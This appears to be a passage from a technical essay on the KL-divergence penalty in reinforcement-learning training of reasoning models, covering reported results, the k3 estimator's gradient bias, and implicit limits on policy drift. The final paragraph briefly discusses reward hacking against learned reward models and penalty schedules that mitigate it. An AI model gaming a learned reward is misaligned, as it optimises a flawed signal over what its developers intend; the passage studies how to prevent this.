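Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering, have removed the penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo all performed well without it. Tests for Open-Reasoner-Zero suggested that the penalty was unnecessary and stopped responses from growing longer. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large improvements, so good results alone don't show whether it should be removed.

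The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares staged training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with β at 0.001 and at zero. In the second stage, with β at 0.001, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference was close to zero, and its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The developers set β to zero for the models they released.

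This is good evidence against that implementation, but weaker evidence against the penalised objective. With pass-or-fail rewards, β = 0.001 hardly constrains the exact optimum, so the stall must have come from the training procedure. The developers also used a common estimator called k3, which computes u − 1 − log u for each sampled token, where u is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Its average is KL(π‖π_ref), but differentiating it with the samples held fixed gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). The penalty therefore strongly discouraged the policy from making anything the reference might write very unlikely, which the objective behind the tilted policy doesn't do.

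Other developers found the penalty useful. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs it kept entropy up and made training more stable than two other remedies had. The penalty also came to dominate the loss and stall progress, so the developers periodically reset the reference. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a model learning to reason about space from video easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty does not guarantee stability, though. In Huang and colleagues' long runs in 2026, accuracy eventually dropped both with and without one.

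Even without a penalty, several features of training limit how far a model moves from its starting behaviour. Training can reinforce only responses that the model samples, and developers use low learning rates and restrict the size of each update. With a pass-or-fail reward, the signal also disappears once every sampled response passes. These features probably explain why models trained using GRPO without a penalty forgot so little in the experiments by Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues. None of them caps the total divergence, because small updates can add up, and a longer run or a harder set of problems could move the model further from where it started.

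Removing the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model. The model's scores have no threshold at which the training signal stops, and they become less reliable as the text moves away from the samples used to train the model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three ways to use the penalty. Dividing β by the number of the current phase worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference at each phase worked better still. If every phase reached its optimum, the last two methods would produce the same policy. The paper attributes the difference to the reset penalty, which keeps the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous phase.
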